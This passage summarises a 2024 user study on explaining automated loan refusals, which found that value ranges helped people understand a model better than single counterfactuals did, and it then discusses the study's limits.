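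Some evidence suggests that people understand an explanation better when it gives ranges of values that would have changed the decision, rather than a single set. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) trained a model on public loan data and asked 252 people to imagine that it had refused them a loan. Some saw a single set of values that would have led to approval, while others saw a range for each feature, such as an income between $1,000 and $1,500. People who saw ranges answered more questions about the system correctly, felt that they understood it better and were more confident in their answers. The explanations appeared as numbers, sentences or graphics, and the format affected how quickly people answered but not how well they understood.

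Ranges contain more information than single values, so the result is not surprising. The researchers also used a method that guaranteed the model would approve every combination of values within the ranges. The experiment did not require anyone to earn more money, so it tested whether people understood the model, not whether they could follow its advice or repay a loan afterwards. The participants' comments showed that they also needed a justification, which neither kind of explanation provided. An applicant can learn from a range how much income would have been enough, but not why the lender set the threshold there.
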